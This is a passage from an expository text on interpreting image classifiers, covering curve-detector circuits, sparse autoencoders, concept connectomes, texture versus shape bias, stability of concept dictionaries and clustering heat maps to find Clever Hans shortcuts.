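The filter responds to the stripe's left border, where dark turns to light, but not to the right border. A second filter with the signs reversed does the opposite. Making the whole row brighter by 30 changes neither result. In a full image, repeating the three weights over several rows gives a filter for vertical edges, and rotating the pattern gives filters for other directions. The first layer of a network trained on photographs typically learns smoother versions of these filters, called Gabor filters.

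The next layers can use the same edges to detect a texture or a shape. A unit that gives vertical edges the same weight everywhere in its window responds to vertical stripes wherever they appear there. To detect a shape, a unit has to have weights that depend on position.

Suppose a curve unit responds to a hill-shaped arc. It adds 1 for a rising edge on the left, 1 for a flat edge at the top and 1 for a falling edge on the right. It subtracts 1 for a falling edge on the left and 1 for a rising edge on the right, and then subtracts a constant 2:

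| Image | Matching edges | Opposing edges | Total | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill-shaped arc | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flat line through the top | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Tangled grass, with edges in every direction | 3 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

Without the negative weights, the tangled grass would score as high as the arc. *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds* argues that describing a network as assembling objects from parts is incomplete because it leaves out negative weights, which make up about half the weights in a typical network.

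The real circuit has more stages. InceptionV1 has curve units in four consecutive layers, and those in the third layer, 3b, mainly combine simpler curve and line units from earlier layers. The weights between an early curve unit and a later one form a 5 by 5 grid. Olah and colleagues found that when both units prefer the same direction, the positive weights lie along the arc of the curve. When the units prefer opposite directions, the weights along the arc are negative.

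A car unit can work in much the same way. Suppose it adds the activation for windows in the upper half of its area to the activation for wheels in the lower half, and subtracts 3. A car with activations of 2 for windows and 3 for wheels gives 2 + 3 − 3 = 2. A house with the same windows gives 0, and so does a stack of tyres. An upside-down car also gives 0, because its windows and wheels are in the wrong places. Olah and colleagues found a unit that combines windows above with wheels below in a later layer, 4c.

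In the layer after that, the network spreads the car feature from one unit over several that mainly respond to dogs, which Olah and colleagues present as an example of superposition. Another unit responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible links, so its value is hard to interpret.

Some circuits are more complex than they need to be to recognise an object. For dog heads, the network has separate units for heads facing left and right, and each set inhibits the other. Later units respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues point out that the network could have used a simpler method, detecting eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. They also found more direct connections from these parts to the head units, so the network may use both methods.

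### Testing whether a unit detects curves

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) spent months studying ten curve units in layer 3b. Many of the photographs that most activated unit 379 showed clocks, so it could have been a clock detector. To check, the researchers traced its response back to the units in the previous layer and generated an image that activates those units in the same proportions. That image showed the curve rather than the rest of the clock.

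The researchers also drew artificial curves with different directions and radii. The most effective curves raised a unit's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. Colour and brightness made little difference. Angles produced weaker responses, which grew as the researchers rounded the corner. When they rotated a photograph, one unit's response faded as the next one's rose. But barely visible changes to a curve sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations, so the units are less dependable than their name suggests.

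In another test, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing unit 379's activations. Almost all of the unit's strong responses were to curves, but strong responses are rare, and most images that contained curves produced a weak response or none. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total output, weighted by response strength. The researchers attribute the rest to noise and labelling errors, and they found faint curves that Cammarata had missed. The evidence that unit 379 detects curves is still much stronger for its high activations than for its low ones.

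Researchers can test an explanation read from a network's weights by building a network that follows it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a small network by hand, following the algorithm they had found in InceptionV1. Its curve units responded to artificial curves in roughly the same way as the originals over a range of directions and radii. The algorithm is therefore enough to produce the behaviour, though the original units may also use some of the many small weights that nobody has explained.

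Olah and colleagues suspect that similar features and circuits form in many networks. They found curve units in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet as well, but call this evidence anecdotal.

### The missing curve detectors

Cammarata and colleagues noticed two large gaps and some smaller ones in the directions the ten units cover. They suggested that "double curve" units, which respond to curves in two quite different directions, help fill these gaps.

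Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used sparse autoencoders to look for the missing directions. For layer 3b, the dictionary had eight entries for every channel it was trained on. Some entries matched the known curve units, and others responded to curves in directions that had no unit of their own. The network therefore represented these directions across several units, so a study of single units could not find them.

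The autoencoder split one double curve unit, number 359, mainly into three entries: a left curve, a right curve and a weaker double curve. Gorton suspected that the third was the autoencoder's mistake. With a stronger sparsity penalty, the double curve shrank and the single curves grew, as expected if Gorton was right. But the penalty also biases the autoencoder toward some descriptions over others, so the test doesn't establish whether the network represents the double curve as one feature.

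Gorton calls the paper a very early report and presents examples rather than a systematic count. The autoencoder for 3b covered only one of the layer's parallel branches, the one with 5 by 5 filters. In a later run on the whole layer, even the entry most concentrated in that branch had about 20% of its positive weight elsewhere, so more features may be hidden across branches.

### Finding links between concepts automatically

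Months of work on ten units is impractical for a network with thousands. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, automate the search by linking concepts, each of which can involve many units. CRAFT's recursion also finds sub-concepts in earlier layers, but it doesn't measure how much each one contributes to its parent. VCC explains one class at a time:

1. Run 50 images of the class through the network and record the activations at the chosen layers.
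2. Starting at the deepest chosen layer, cluster the positions in each image into segments. Divide each segment again using the activations of the layer below, and continue down to the earliest layer.
3. Set everything outside a segment to zero, enlarge the segment to the input size and run it through the network again.
4. At each layer, group the segments from all the images with k-means and remove noisy clusters. Each remaining cluster is a concept.
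5. Measure the link between each earlier concept and each later one.
6. Link the last concepts to the class with an ordinary TCAV score.

Step 5 adapts TCAV to two layers inside the network. Let z be the activations of a segment at the earlier layer, g the part of the network between the two layers, q the centre of the later concept and v the concept activation vector of the earlier one. The sensitivity is

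$$S=-\nabla_z\lVert g(z)-q\rVert\cdot v$$

The sensitivity is positive if a small step towards the earlier concept brings the segment closer to the later one. The paper omits the minus sign from the formula, probably by mistake, which would reverse this meaning. The strength of the link is the share of the later concept's segments that have a positive sensitivity. As with TCAV, this measure uses only the sign of each sensitivity and ignores its size, so a strong link can have a small effect.

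In VGG16, the connectome for "tow truck" linked wheels and asphalt to "wheel on the road". A single round of clustering could not reveal this combination of unlike things. Across ten classes and three networks, the number of concepts peaked at about 20, roughly a third of the way through the network. By the last layer it had fallen to about two, typically the object and its background.

Kowal and colleagues also examined a photograph of a tricycle that a ResNet50 labelled "rickshaw". The wheel and handlebars matched concepts from the tricycle connectome, but the folding hood and the background matched rickshaw concepts from the second layer onwards. They say the hood may have caused the mistake. Painting out the hood would have tested this directly, since finding the nearest concept doesn't show what affected the score.

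To validate the links, the researchers averaged their strengths along all paths from a concept to the class. Concepts with higher averages also produced higher class scores when the network received only their segments. Suppressing one concept per layer lowered accuracy faster than moving the activations in random directions, but random directions are a weak baseline. A connectome takes about 15 minutes to compute for four layers and 36 hours for all layers, so a complete map of 1,000 classes is hardly practical.

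### Circuits of units and circuits of connections

VCC's concepts are clusters, so it can't always show which parts of the network compute them. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) use single units instead and trace circuits for one image. They start with the units whose activations for this image are in the top 1% compared with other images, then work forward layer by layer. They link two units if the pair passes two tests.

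The first test sets the source unit to zero and measures how much the activation of each unit in the next layer falls. If the activations of three units fall by 3, 1 and 0, their scores are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The second test takes the images that most strongly activate the source unit and checks how many also strongly activate the target unit. If 4 of 10 do, the score is 0.4. A statistical rule sets the threshold for the first score, and the average over all units sets the threshold for the second. For a photograph of a scoreboard, the method found 17 circuits in a ResNet50, including one for flags and one for a clock.

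These tests favour some kinds of circuit over others. The first counts any increase in the target's response as zero, so it misses inhibition. It also silences only one unit at a time, so it finds no link when either of two sources is enough to excite the target, as with the zebra behind the tree trunk. The second test favours links within one theme, such as from blue tones to blue scales. A window unit that responds most strongly to houses might share few images with the car unit, so the method would reject a link that is central to recognising cars.

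Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, select connections instead of units. Their method, Vi-CD, is for vision transformers, in which each component adds its output to a running total that later components read. The components are attention heads, which move information between image patches, and small networks that process each patch separately. The method works as follows:

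1. Pair each photograph with a copy in which a generative model has painted background over the object.
2. Run both through the network and record every component's output.
3. For one connection, replace what the original photograph contributes with what the copy contributes.
4. If the class score barely changes, remove the connection from the circuit and leave the replacement in place.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the other connections.

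Suppose the score is 5.00 and replacing one connection lowers it to 4.95. The method discards that connection, but keeps another whose replacement lowers the score to 3.20. If two connections carry the same evidence, it discards whichever it tests first and keeps the second. The result is therefore one sufficient circuit, and there may be others.

Żukowska and colleagues report circuits that preserve accuracy and are up to ten times smaller than those from earlier methods. They also used circuits to correct *typographic attacks*, in which text added to a photograph makes CLIP choose the wrong class. They found the circuit for the attack and removed the direction associated with the text from its activations. Such a correction is better evidence that the circuit does what its name suggests than a diagram is.

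However, a class circuit from Vi-CD can't show reliance on the background. The painted copy has the same background as the original, so a connection that carries only information about the grass contributes almost the same amount in both runs, and the method discards it. That information still reaches the output through the discarded connections, so an analyst who sees a small "zebra" circuit with perfect accuracy could wrongly conclude that the grass plays no part.

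Circuits may also change with the images used to find them. Żukowska and colleagues describe *Certified Circuits* (2026) as guaranteeing, for circuits made of units, that the choice of units stays the same after a limited number of changes to the dataset.

### Units that respond in the same places

*Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2023) groups units by where they respond, without tracing any weights. Its method, MAGE (Maximum Activation Groups Extraction), has five steps:

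1. Divide each image into patches.
2. Run every patch through the network up to the last convolutional layer.
3. For each channel, find the patch that excites it most and record the patch's position.
4. Repeat this over many images, so that each channel has a list of positions.
5. Cluster the lists with k-means.

Suppose channel A peaks at row 2, column 3 in one image and at row 5, column 1 in another. Its list of peak positions is (2, 3, 5, 1). If channel B's list is (2, 4, 5, 1) and channel C's is (7, 7, 1, 6), the distance is 1 between A and B and about 9 between A and C, so A and B form a group. These groups apply to the whole dataset, whereas Lambert and colleagues' channel clusters each applied to one image.

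Channels that respond in the same place can be detecting different things. The channels for a small dog's eyes and fur, for example, could peak in the same patch in nearly every photograph. If an image contains two dogs, two channels for eyes could peak on different animals and look unrelated. Every channel also has a strongest patch in every image, even if its pattern is absent, so the positions listed for a channel that detects a rare cue would be mostly arbitrary. MAGE is useful for reducing hundreds of channels to a readable number of groups, but these groups are an analyst's construction and needn't match any combination that the network computes.

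### Weak and strong responses of one unit

Researchers often name a unit after the images that activate it most. A common method uses only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations, so the name may not fit the rest. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, use k-means to divide a unit's non-zero activations into five ranges, from weak to strong. For each range, they search for a combination of up to three labelled concepts, such as "street and not building", whose outlines best match the places where the unit responds at that strength.

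La Rosa and colleagues applied this to 128 units in the last layer of a ResNet18. In 93% of units, the weakest activation range got a description like "black or blue or grey", and in 37% the second weakest did too. Such descriptions almost never appeared in the three stronger ranges. Untrained networks got them at every activation strength, so the researchers treat such descriptions as a sign that the unit isn't responding to anything specific.

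Stronger responses often had narrower meanings. One unit, for example, responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. Another had unrelated meanings in different ranges of activation, including windmills, closets and amusement parks. In the researchers' judgement, about 85% of units had unrelated meanings somewhere in the five ranges. An earlier study that looked only at the strongest activations reported 31%. The comparison is rough because five ranges give more chances to find an unrelated label, and La Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that such judgements are subjective. The descriptions also matched the units' responses only loosely. In the strongest range, the overlap between the two was only 9% of the total area they covered.

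A heat map that shows every non-zero activation can therefore mix a unit's main meaning with other meanings or noise. A name based on strong responses may not apply to a photograph that activates the unit weakly, so it is safer to check example images at several activation strengths before naming the unit.

### Texture or shape

A network with units for curves, wheels and dog heads may still base its decisions mostly on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) tested this with images whose shape and texture come from different classes, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. *Shape bias* is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. If a network classifies 20 of 100 such images as "cat", 60 as "elephant" and 20 as something else, its shape bias is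 20/(20 + 60) = 25%.

People had a shape bias of about 96%, and a standard ResNet-50 had one of about 22%. Geirhos and colleagues then trained the same architecture on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which each photograph has the texture of a random painting, so texture no longer predicts the label. The shape bias of the network trained this way was about 81%. A preference for texture therefore depends heavily on the training data and is not built into CNNs.

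Later models score much higher. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) reports 87% for its largest transformer. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) reports 99% for Imagen, an image generator adapted to classify images. The 22% figure no longer describes image models in general, although many applications still use networks like the ResNet-50.

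Researchers disagree about what the test measures. Shape bias measures how often a network classifies by shape rather than texture when the two conflict, so it can't show how much the network relies on either one. A network that relies almost equally on both but always gives texture slightly more weight would score 0%. The score also leaves out every answer that matches neither cue, so two networks with the same shape bias may recognise very different numbers of shapes. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020, *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*) could still identify an object's shape from the activations of texture-biased networks.

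Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppress shape, texture or colour separately and measure the loss of accuracy, which avoids setting these cues against each other. They conclude that CNNs trained on ImageNet rely mainly on *local shape*, such as the outline of an ear or a short stretch of contour, and that newer architectures and training methods reduce this reliance. Colour mattered more in medical images, and texture mattered more in satellite images.

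The two papers may contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Painting elephant skin over a cat changes the texture and the small edges and curves inside the outline, so a network that relies on local shape could fail the original test too. Much of the dispute depends on whether a wrinkle or a tuft of fur counts as texture or as a small shape. Olah and colleagues had already noted that people lack clear language to distinguish an object detector from a texture detector that correlates with an object.

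Kowal and colleagues found fewer low-level concepts in networks trained on Stylized ImageNet than in ordinary ones. They suggest that these networks depend less on texture, which fits Geirhos and colleagues' results. However, the number of concepts doesn't measure how much a network relies on each one.

### What an object-shaped region can hide

A region that fits a zebra's outline exactly makes it look as if the classifier recognised the shape of a zebra, but ACE's stitched images showed that patches of skin alone can be enough. Hiding the whole region can't separate the two explanations, so an analyst has to change the texture and the shape one at a time. Filling the animal with plain grey keeps the outline and removes the texture. Cutting the region into small squares and shuffling them keeps most of the texture but destroys the arrangement. In a made-up example, the scores might be:

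| Image | Score for "zebra" |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 |
| Outline filled with grey | 0.10 |
| Region with its squares shuffled | 0.75 |
| Same background, no animal | 0.05 |

Here the stripes alone produce most of the score, and the outline adds very little. The size of the squares matters because large ones could each contain a complete ear or hoof, and small ones cut up the stripes. Shuffling also creates new edges between the squares, so the test is worth repeating with different sizes.

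When a masking method hides a perfectly outlined region, it leaves the same kind of grey outline as in the second row. A classifier that relies on shape may still recognise the zebra-shaped hole. Its score would then barely fall, and the region would look unimportant. A looser mask, such as a rectangle around the animal, removes the outline too but hides some of the background.

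## Whether grouped explanations are stable and help people

Grouping involves choices that have nothing to do with the classifier, such as the random starting point, the example images and each group's name. If changing one of these changes the explanation, part of the explanation reflects that choice rather than the classifier. A stable explanation can still be useless to its reader, so its usefulness has to be tested in experiments with people.

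### Whether the same groups come back

To test stability, an analyst reruns the grouping with another random seed or another set of images and checks which groups return. The order of the groups has no meaning, as *DUNE* (2026) explains, so the first concept in one run may correspond to the seventh in the next. The standard solution is the one-to-one pairing that Fel and colleagues used for autoencoders, which makes the pairs as similar as possible overall. Suppose two runs on zebra photographs have these cosine similarities:

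| First run | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Mane | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Grass | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Pairing stripes with A, its closest match, leaves mane with B and grass with C, for a total of 0.95 + 0.50 + 0.40 = 1.85. The best pairing is stripes with B, mane with A and grass with C, which totals 2.20, or 0.73 on average. If anything above 0.7 counts as a match, two of the three concepts recur. It is useful to report this count with the average, because the average alone doesn't show that grass did not recur.

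By this measure, an ordinary ReLU autoencoder on DINOv2 scored 0.71, better than the top-k version's 0.54. Fel and colleagues saw a similar trend when they changed 5% or 10% of the images instead of the seed. In one of their examples, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had a similarity of only 0.58 to its closest match in another run.

Changing the random seed does not test the stability of some methods. *CPG-PAD* (2026) identifies concepts that reveal a printed photograph or a mask held up to a face-recognition camera. Its factorisation always starts from the same k-means result, so the paper varies another setting instead. The top five concepts then matched at 97.1% on average, the top ten at 93.7% and all 15 at 84.4%. If each set contains the one before, the last five concepts averaged only 66%. The paper compares these figures with 5.5% for random directions, an easy baseline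 to beat. Two unrelated concepts from the same activations would be a harder baseline, because they often share whatever is common to all the images.

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the instability of sparse autoencoders to the encoder, which estimates the amount of every concept in a single step. Training then adjusts the dictionary to fit these rough estimates. Its method replaces the encoder by solving for the amounts separately for each set of activations, as factorisation does. On two vision models and two language models, the average similarity between runs was 0.84, which is 17.6% higher than the average of six kinds of autoencoder but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. For CLIP, about 9,000 of the 12,288 dictionary entries had an average similarity above 0.7 with their matches in the other two runs, compared with about 4,000 for a ReLU autoencoder.

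Duplicate entries can inflate the average, because concepts that a dictionary repeats many times are easy to match. Choi and colleagues also tested their method without the penalty that keeps simultaneously active entries apart. For CLIP, this version scored 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the full method, but 5,564 of its entries were near-copies of others.

Large groups of dictionary entries were more stable than small ones. When Choi and colleagues clustered the dictionary for CLIP, clusters of about 192 entries agreed between training runs as well as clusters from two k-means runs on a single dictionary. With about three entries per cluster, agreement fell to 88% of that level. So an explanation with a few dozen broad groups may be reproducible even when many individual features are not, though this result comes from an unusually consistent method.

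A concept can recur across runs without being one the network uses. On artificial data with known directions, Choi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between a dictionary's consistency across runs and its similarity to the correct dictionary. That data consisted of sparse sums of fixed directions, as the method assumes, but real activations may not have this structure. A method that returned the layer's channels would be perfectly stable. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) therefore calls for methods with a proof that only one set of concepts could have produced the data. Factorisation lacks such a proof in general. In the earlier example with stripes and grass, two dictionaries fitted the data equally well, yet a program with a fixed starting point could return the same one every time.

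### Neat clusters without a trained classifier

An analyst can group patches of grass into a tidy cluster by colour alone, without a network. An untrained network, whose weights are random, also keeps much of a photograph's structure, because even a random filter responds differently to stripes and to plain sky. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) gave an early demonstration by generating textures from an untrained VGG. Using more of its layers produced textures with larger-scale organisation, much as in a trained network. The paper raises the question of how much such pictures can reveal about training when the architecture alone can produce them.

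ACE's odd-one-out test compared its clusters with hand-labelled concepts, so we don't know how well people would have done with clusters from an untrained network or clusters based on colour. If they had spotted the odd one out in 90% of the colour clusters, we would learn little about the classifier from a result of 99% on ACE's clusters.

One of two controls for dictionaries keeps the trained network but replaces the autoencoder with a random one, to test whether training the dictionary matters. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies this control at four layers of CLIP, using features that are active less than 0.1% of the time and pictures that activate them to different degrees. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 were clearly more coherent than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous.

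In the paper's language model results, an autoencoder with its dictionary frozen at random directions reproduced 43% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for a trained dictionary. But the score for detecting a known property with a single feature fell only from 0.72 to 0.67. Since random directions do nearly as well on this detection test, it is poor evidence that training found the right ones.

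The other control trains the autoencoder normally, but on a network with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that several common scores do not always separate trained networks from random ones. Its experiments used language models, but Klotz and colleagues found a similar result in tests on images, where a widely used coherence score barely changed when they replaced the activations with random ones.

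A similar check for heat maps replaces the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. The map should change because the network no longer computes the same answer. *SUNY* (2023) reports that its maps pass, and shows this for one photograph and one network, VGG16. Passing means that the explanation depends on the weights, but it could still be wrong about which parts of the image matter.

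Fel and colleagues also compared their dictionaries with the weights of the last layer. For each class, they measured how similar the closest dictionary entry was to the direction that raises the class score, then averaged these similarities over all classes. For a ConvNeXt, a top-k autoencoder scored 0.17 with either 512 or 32,000 entries, while the archetypal version scored 0.56 with 32,000. The best of 32,000 random directions in that layer, which has 2,048 channels, would score about 0.09, so 0.17 is weak. But a useful concept can also score low. Stripes, for example, could count towards both "zebra" and "tiger" without lying close to the direction of either class.

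### The images behind a concept

TCAV and similar methods need a *probe dataset*, a set of images that people have already labelled with concepts. In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues used two probe datasets, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), to explain a single ResNet18 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene.

The simplest of their three methods fits a formula that predicts the network's answer from the concept labels. For "hockey arena", the top concepts included grandstand, goal and ice rink with ADE20k, but were plaything and road with Pascal. For "corn field", the top concepts with Pascal were tyre, sky and dog. The network was the same for both datasets, so the differences come entirely from the probe images.

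TCAV's concept vectors differed just as much. For 32 concepts in both datasets, the two vectors' cosine similarity averaged about 0.08, which is nearly perpendicular, even though both vectors detected their concept well. This is possible because a concept usually affects many channels. Suppose dogs raise two channels equally. If the first dataset also contains cats, which raise the second channel, the linear classifier relies on the first channel, and the vector for "dog" is (1, 0). If the second dataset contains sheep, which raise the first channel, the vector is (0, 1). Both vectors detect dogs, but a class score that depends only on the first channel is sensitive to (1, 0) and not to (0, 1).

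Ramaswamy and colleagues also question whether the network could have used the concepts. They trained linear classifiers to predict each concept from a ResNet18's activations, and compared their average precision, adjusted for how common each label is, with the scene classifier's. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than any of the concepts in its explanation, including toilet (39.9%) and shower (18.8%). They argue that a network is unlikely to recognise bathrooms by their toilets if toilets are harder to recognise. This is a good reason for suspicion but not proof, because a small object may be hard to detect from activations that summarise the whole picture, and a rough toilet detector that often fails could still contribute to the network's score for "bathroom".

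One recommendation is to use probe images that resemble the classifier's training data, but few labelled datasets exist. ACE and CRAFT don't need labels because they find concepts in images of the class being explained. The concepts they find still depend on which images the analyst collects. For example, they can't find a watermark concept if none of the images has a watermark.

### Predicting the classifier's answers

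A good explanation should help people predict what the classifier will do, and the tests of CRAFT measured this. *ConSim* (2025) describes a similar experiment for text classifiers, in which participants first read a description of the task, perhaps with a list of important concepts.

The experiment needs a group without explanations. If an image classifier is right 90% of the time, someone who names what is in each picture will predict 90% of its answers. Explanations can improve predictions mainly on the other 10%, so the test should include many images that the classifier gets wrong.

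After marking the concepts in a photograph, Ramaswamy and colleagues' 125 participants also chose which of four answers the network had given, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The group without concepts saw ten example images for each answer:

| Explanation | Correct predictions | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
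| Example images | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

Adding concepts took people more time and did not improve accuracy. The 4.8-point lead over example images is well within chance, since the standard error of that difference is roughly 7 points if the groups were about equal in size. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether any of the four helped.

The concept groups also had an advantage because the study used only photographs for which the formula, given correct concept labels, agrees with the network. The study obtained these participants' predictions by applying the formula to the concepts they marked and taking the top-ranked class. Someone who marked every concept correctly would therefore have scored 100%, so the 35 points these groups lost came from mistakes in recognising the concepts. An explanation can match the classifier perfectly and still fail because people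 can't tell whether a photograph contains, for example, a "sconce".

CRAFT's tests included a group without explanations, and the explanations helped participants with the husky and wolf images but not with the fox images. In a small 2026 study, students rated ShapBPT's maps the most helpful, but such preferences are no substitute for tests like CRAFT's because the students didn't have to predict anything with the maps.

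Experiments with people are slow, so *ConSim* also allows a language model to take the participant's place. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such a model can bypass the explanation by classifying the text itself, in which case a correct prediction would not show whether the explanation helped. A model that can process images could do the same with photographs. To discourage this, one version of the paper's instructions tells the model to reproduce the classifier's output even where it would disagree.

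### Clustering whole explanations to find shortcuts

People can also use explanations to look for faults, but nobody can inspect a heat map for every image in a large dataset. *Spectral Relevance Analysis* (SpRAy) clusters the maps, so that a person has to look at only a few typical ones. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced it. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer. The method has four steps:

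1. Compute an attribution map for every image of a class, using layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size.
3. Group them with *spectral clustering*, which links similar maps and looks for parts of the resulting network that have few links between them.
4. Use the *eigengap* to decide how many clusters there are, and inspect them.

Suppose there are four maps. Maps 1 and 2 are similar, with a link of weight 1, and so are maps 3 and 4. Maps 2 and 3 have a weak link of 0.1. Spectral clustering puts these weights into a table called the graph Laplacian, with each map's total link weight on the diagonal and the negative of each link's weight elsewhere:

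$$L=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0&0\\-1&1.1&-0.1&0\\0&-0.1&1.1&-1\\0&0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. Each value at or near zero corresponds to a group that is almost separate from the rest. The large jump after the second value, called the eigengap, indicates two clusters.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied the method to PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. They compared a neural network with a *Fisher vector* classifier, an older design that summarises hand-designed edge descriptors. The Fisher vector classifier's attribution maps for "horse" fell into four clusters. One showed a horse and rider, and another showed hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two highlighted a line of text in the corner of the picture that gave its source, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this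 source tag, and apparently nobody had noticed it in years of using the benchmark.

The problem was hard to see from the accuracy figures. The Fisher vector classifier had an average precision of 80.5% on horses, almost the same as the network's 81.6%. This was slightly suspicious, because the classifier was 12 points behind the network over all classes.

Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the pictures to confirm the shortcut. After they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier labelled it "horse". These individual examples show that the tag can determine the classifier's output, but measuring how often it does would require removing the tag from every picture that has one.

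The researchers had first noticed the tag in individual heat maps, so the clustering only rediscovered it. A second shortcut, in the neural network, is better evidence for the method because they had missed it when they looked through the heat maps for all 20 classes. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had filled the empty space by repeating the pixels at the border. For aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used it to identify them. The clusters for "aeroplane" pointed to the padding, and changing it strongly affected the network's output.

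Someone still has to decide which clusters are shortcuts. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adds a score that ranks clusters by how clearly they stand apart from the others. The ranking helps people decide which clusters to inspect first, but a legitimate strategy can stand apart too, such as recognising a horse by its head when the body is out of view.

The method also compares maps by where the attribution falls, so it may miss a watermark that appears in a different place in every picture, or a colour tint that covers the whole picture. The method needs enough images of each kind too. If 990 of 1,000 horse pictures had the tag, the ten without it would hardly form a cluster, and relying on the tag would look like the normal way to recognise a horse.

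*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) supports this concern. It tested five ways of correcting a classifier that relies on a shortcut. Four of them require knowing which training images contain the shortcut, and the researchers used SpRAy to identify those images. They report that SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few images broke the link between the shortcut and the class.

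The most consistently effective correction, counterfactual knowledge distillation, doesn't need this information. A generative model alters each picture slightly until the classifier changes its answer, and a person or a trusted model then checks whether the altered picture belongs to the new class. If the answer changes from "not smiling" to "smiling" when the mouth is the same and only a watermark has become more visible, the classifier is using the watermark as a shortcut, and the altered picture is added to the training data with its original label. Unlike a heat map, each altered picture is itself an intervention, because altering it changed the classifier's answer.

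### Names that claim too much

The source-tag clusters were easy to name because the attribution fell on a small piece of text. Most clusters are vaguer, and their names depend on the available concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues also used their two probe datasets to name 123 neurons by the labelled concept that best matched each one, and 60 neurons got very different names. One was "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The name from one dataset usually fell below the minimum score in the other, which is evidence against the neurons responding to both concepts. The winning names were also weak matches. On a scale where 1 is perfect, "pool table" scored 0.069 and "horse" 0.171.

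A name can also be broader than the feature. Choi and colleagues found a dictionary entry for golden retrievers that corresponded to six entries in a larger dictionary, for details such as fur, tails and muzzles. All six were active mainly for retrievers, so someone who saw only the images that activated them most might call each one "golden retriever". If the fur entry then had a high attribution, a reader could think the classifier had recognised the whole dog, when fur might have been enough.

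A language model that names a cluster from its top images can make the same mistake, and fluent wording can make a guess look like a finding. One test is to give the name to someone who hasn't seen the cluster and ask which new images belong to it. Suppose the cluster is active in 12 of 100 new photographs:

| Name | Photographs that fit the name | Of these, active | Share of the 12 found |
|---|---|---|---|
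| Stripes | 30 | 10 (33%) | 83% |
| Zebra stripes | 11 | 9 (82%) | 75% |

The label "stripes" covers slightly more of the photographs that activate the cluster, but two thirds of the pictures it describes, such as shirts and road crossings, don't activate it. "Zebra stripes" is the better name, though it may be too specific. The cluster could respond to any black-and-white pattern, and zebras may just be the most common example in this set. Testing the cluster on photographs of chessboards and piano keys would help settle this.
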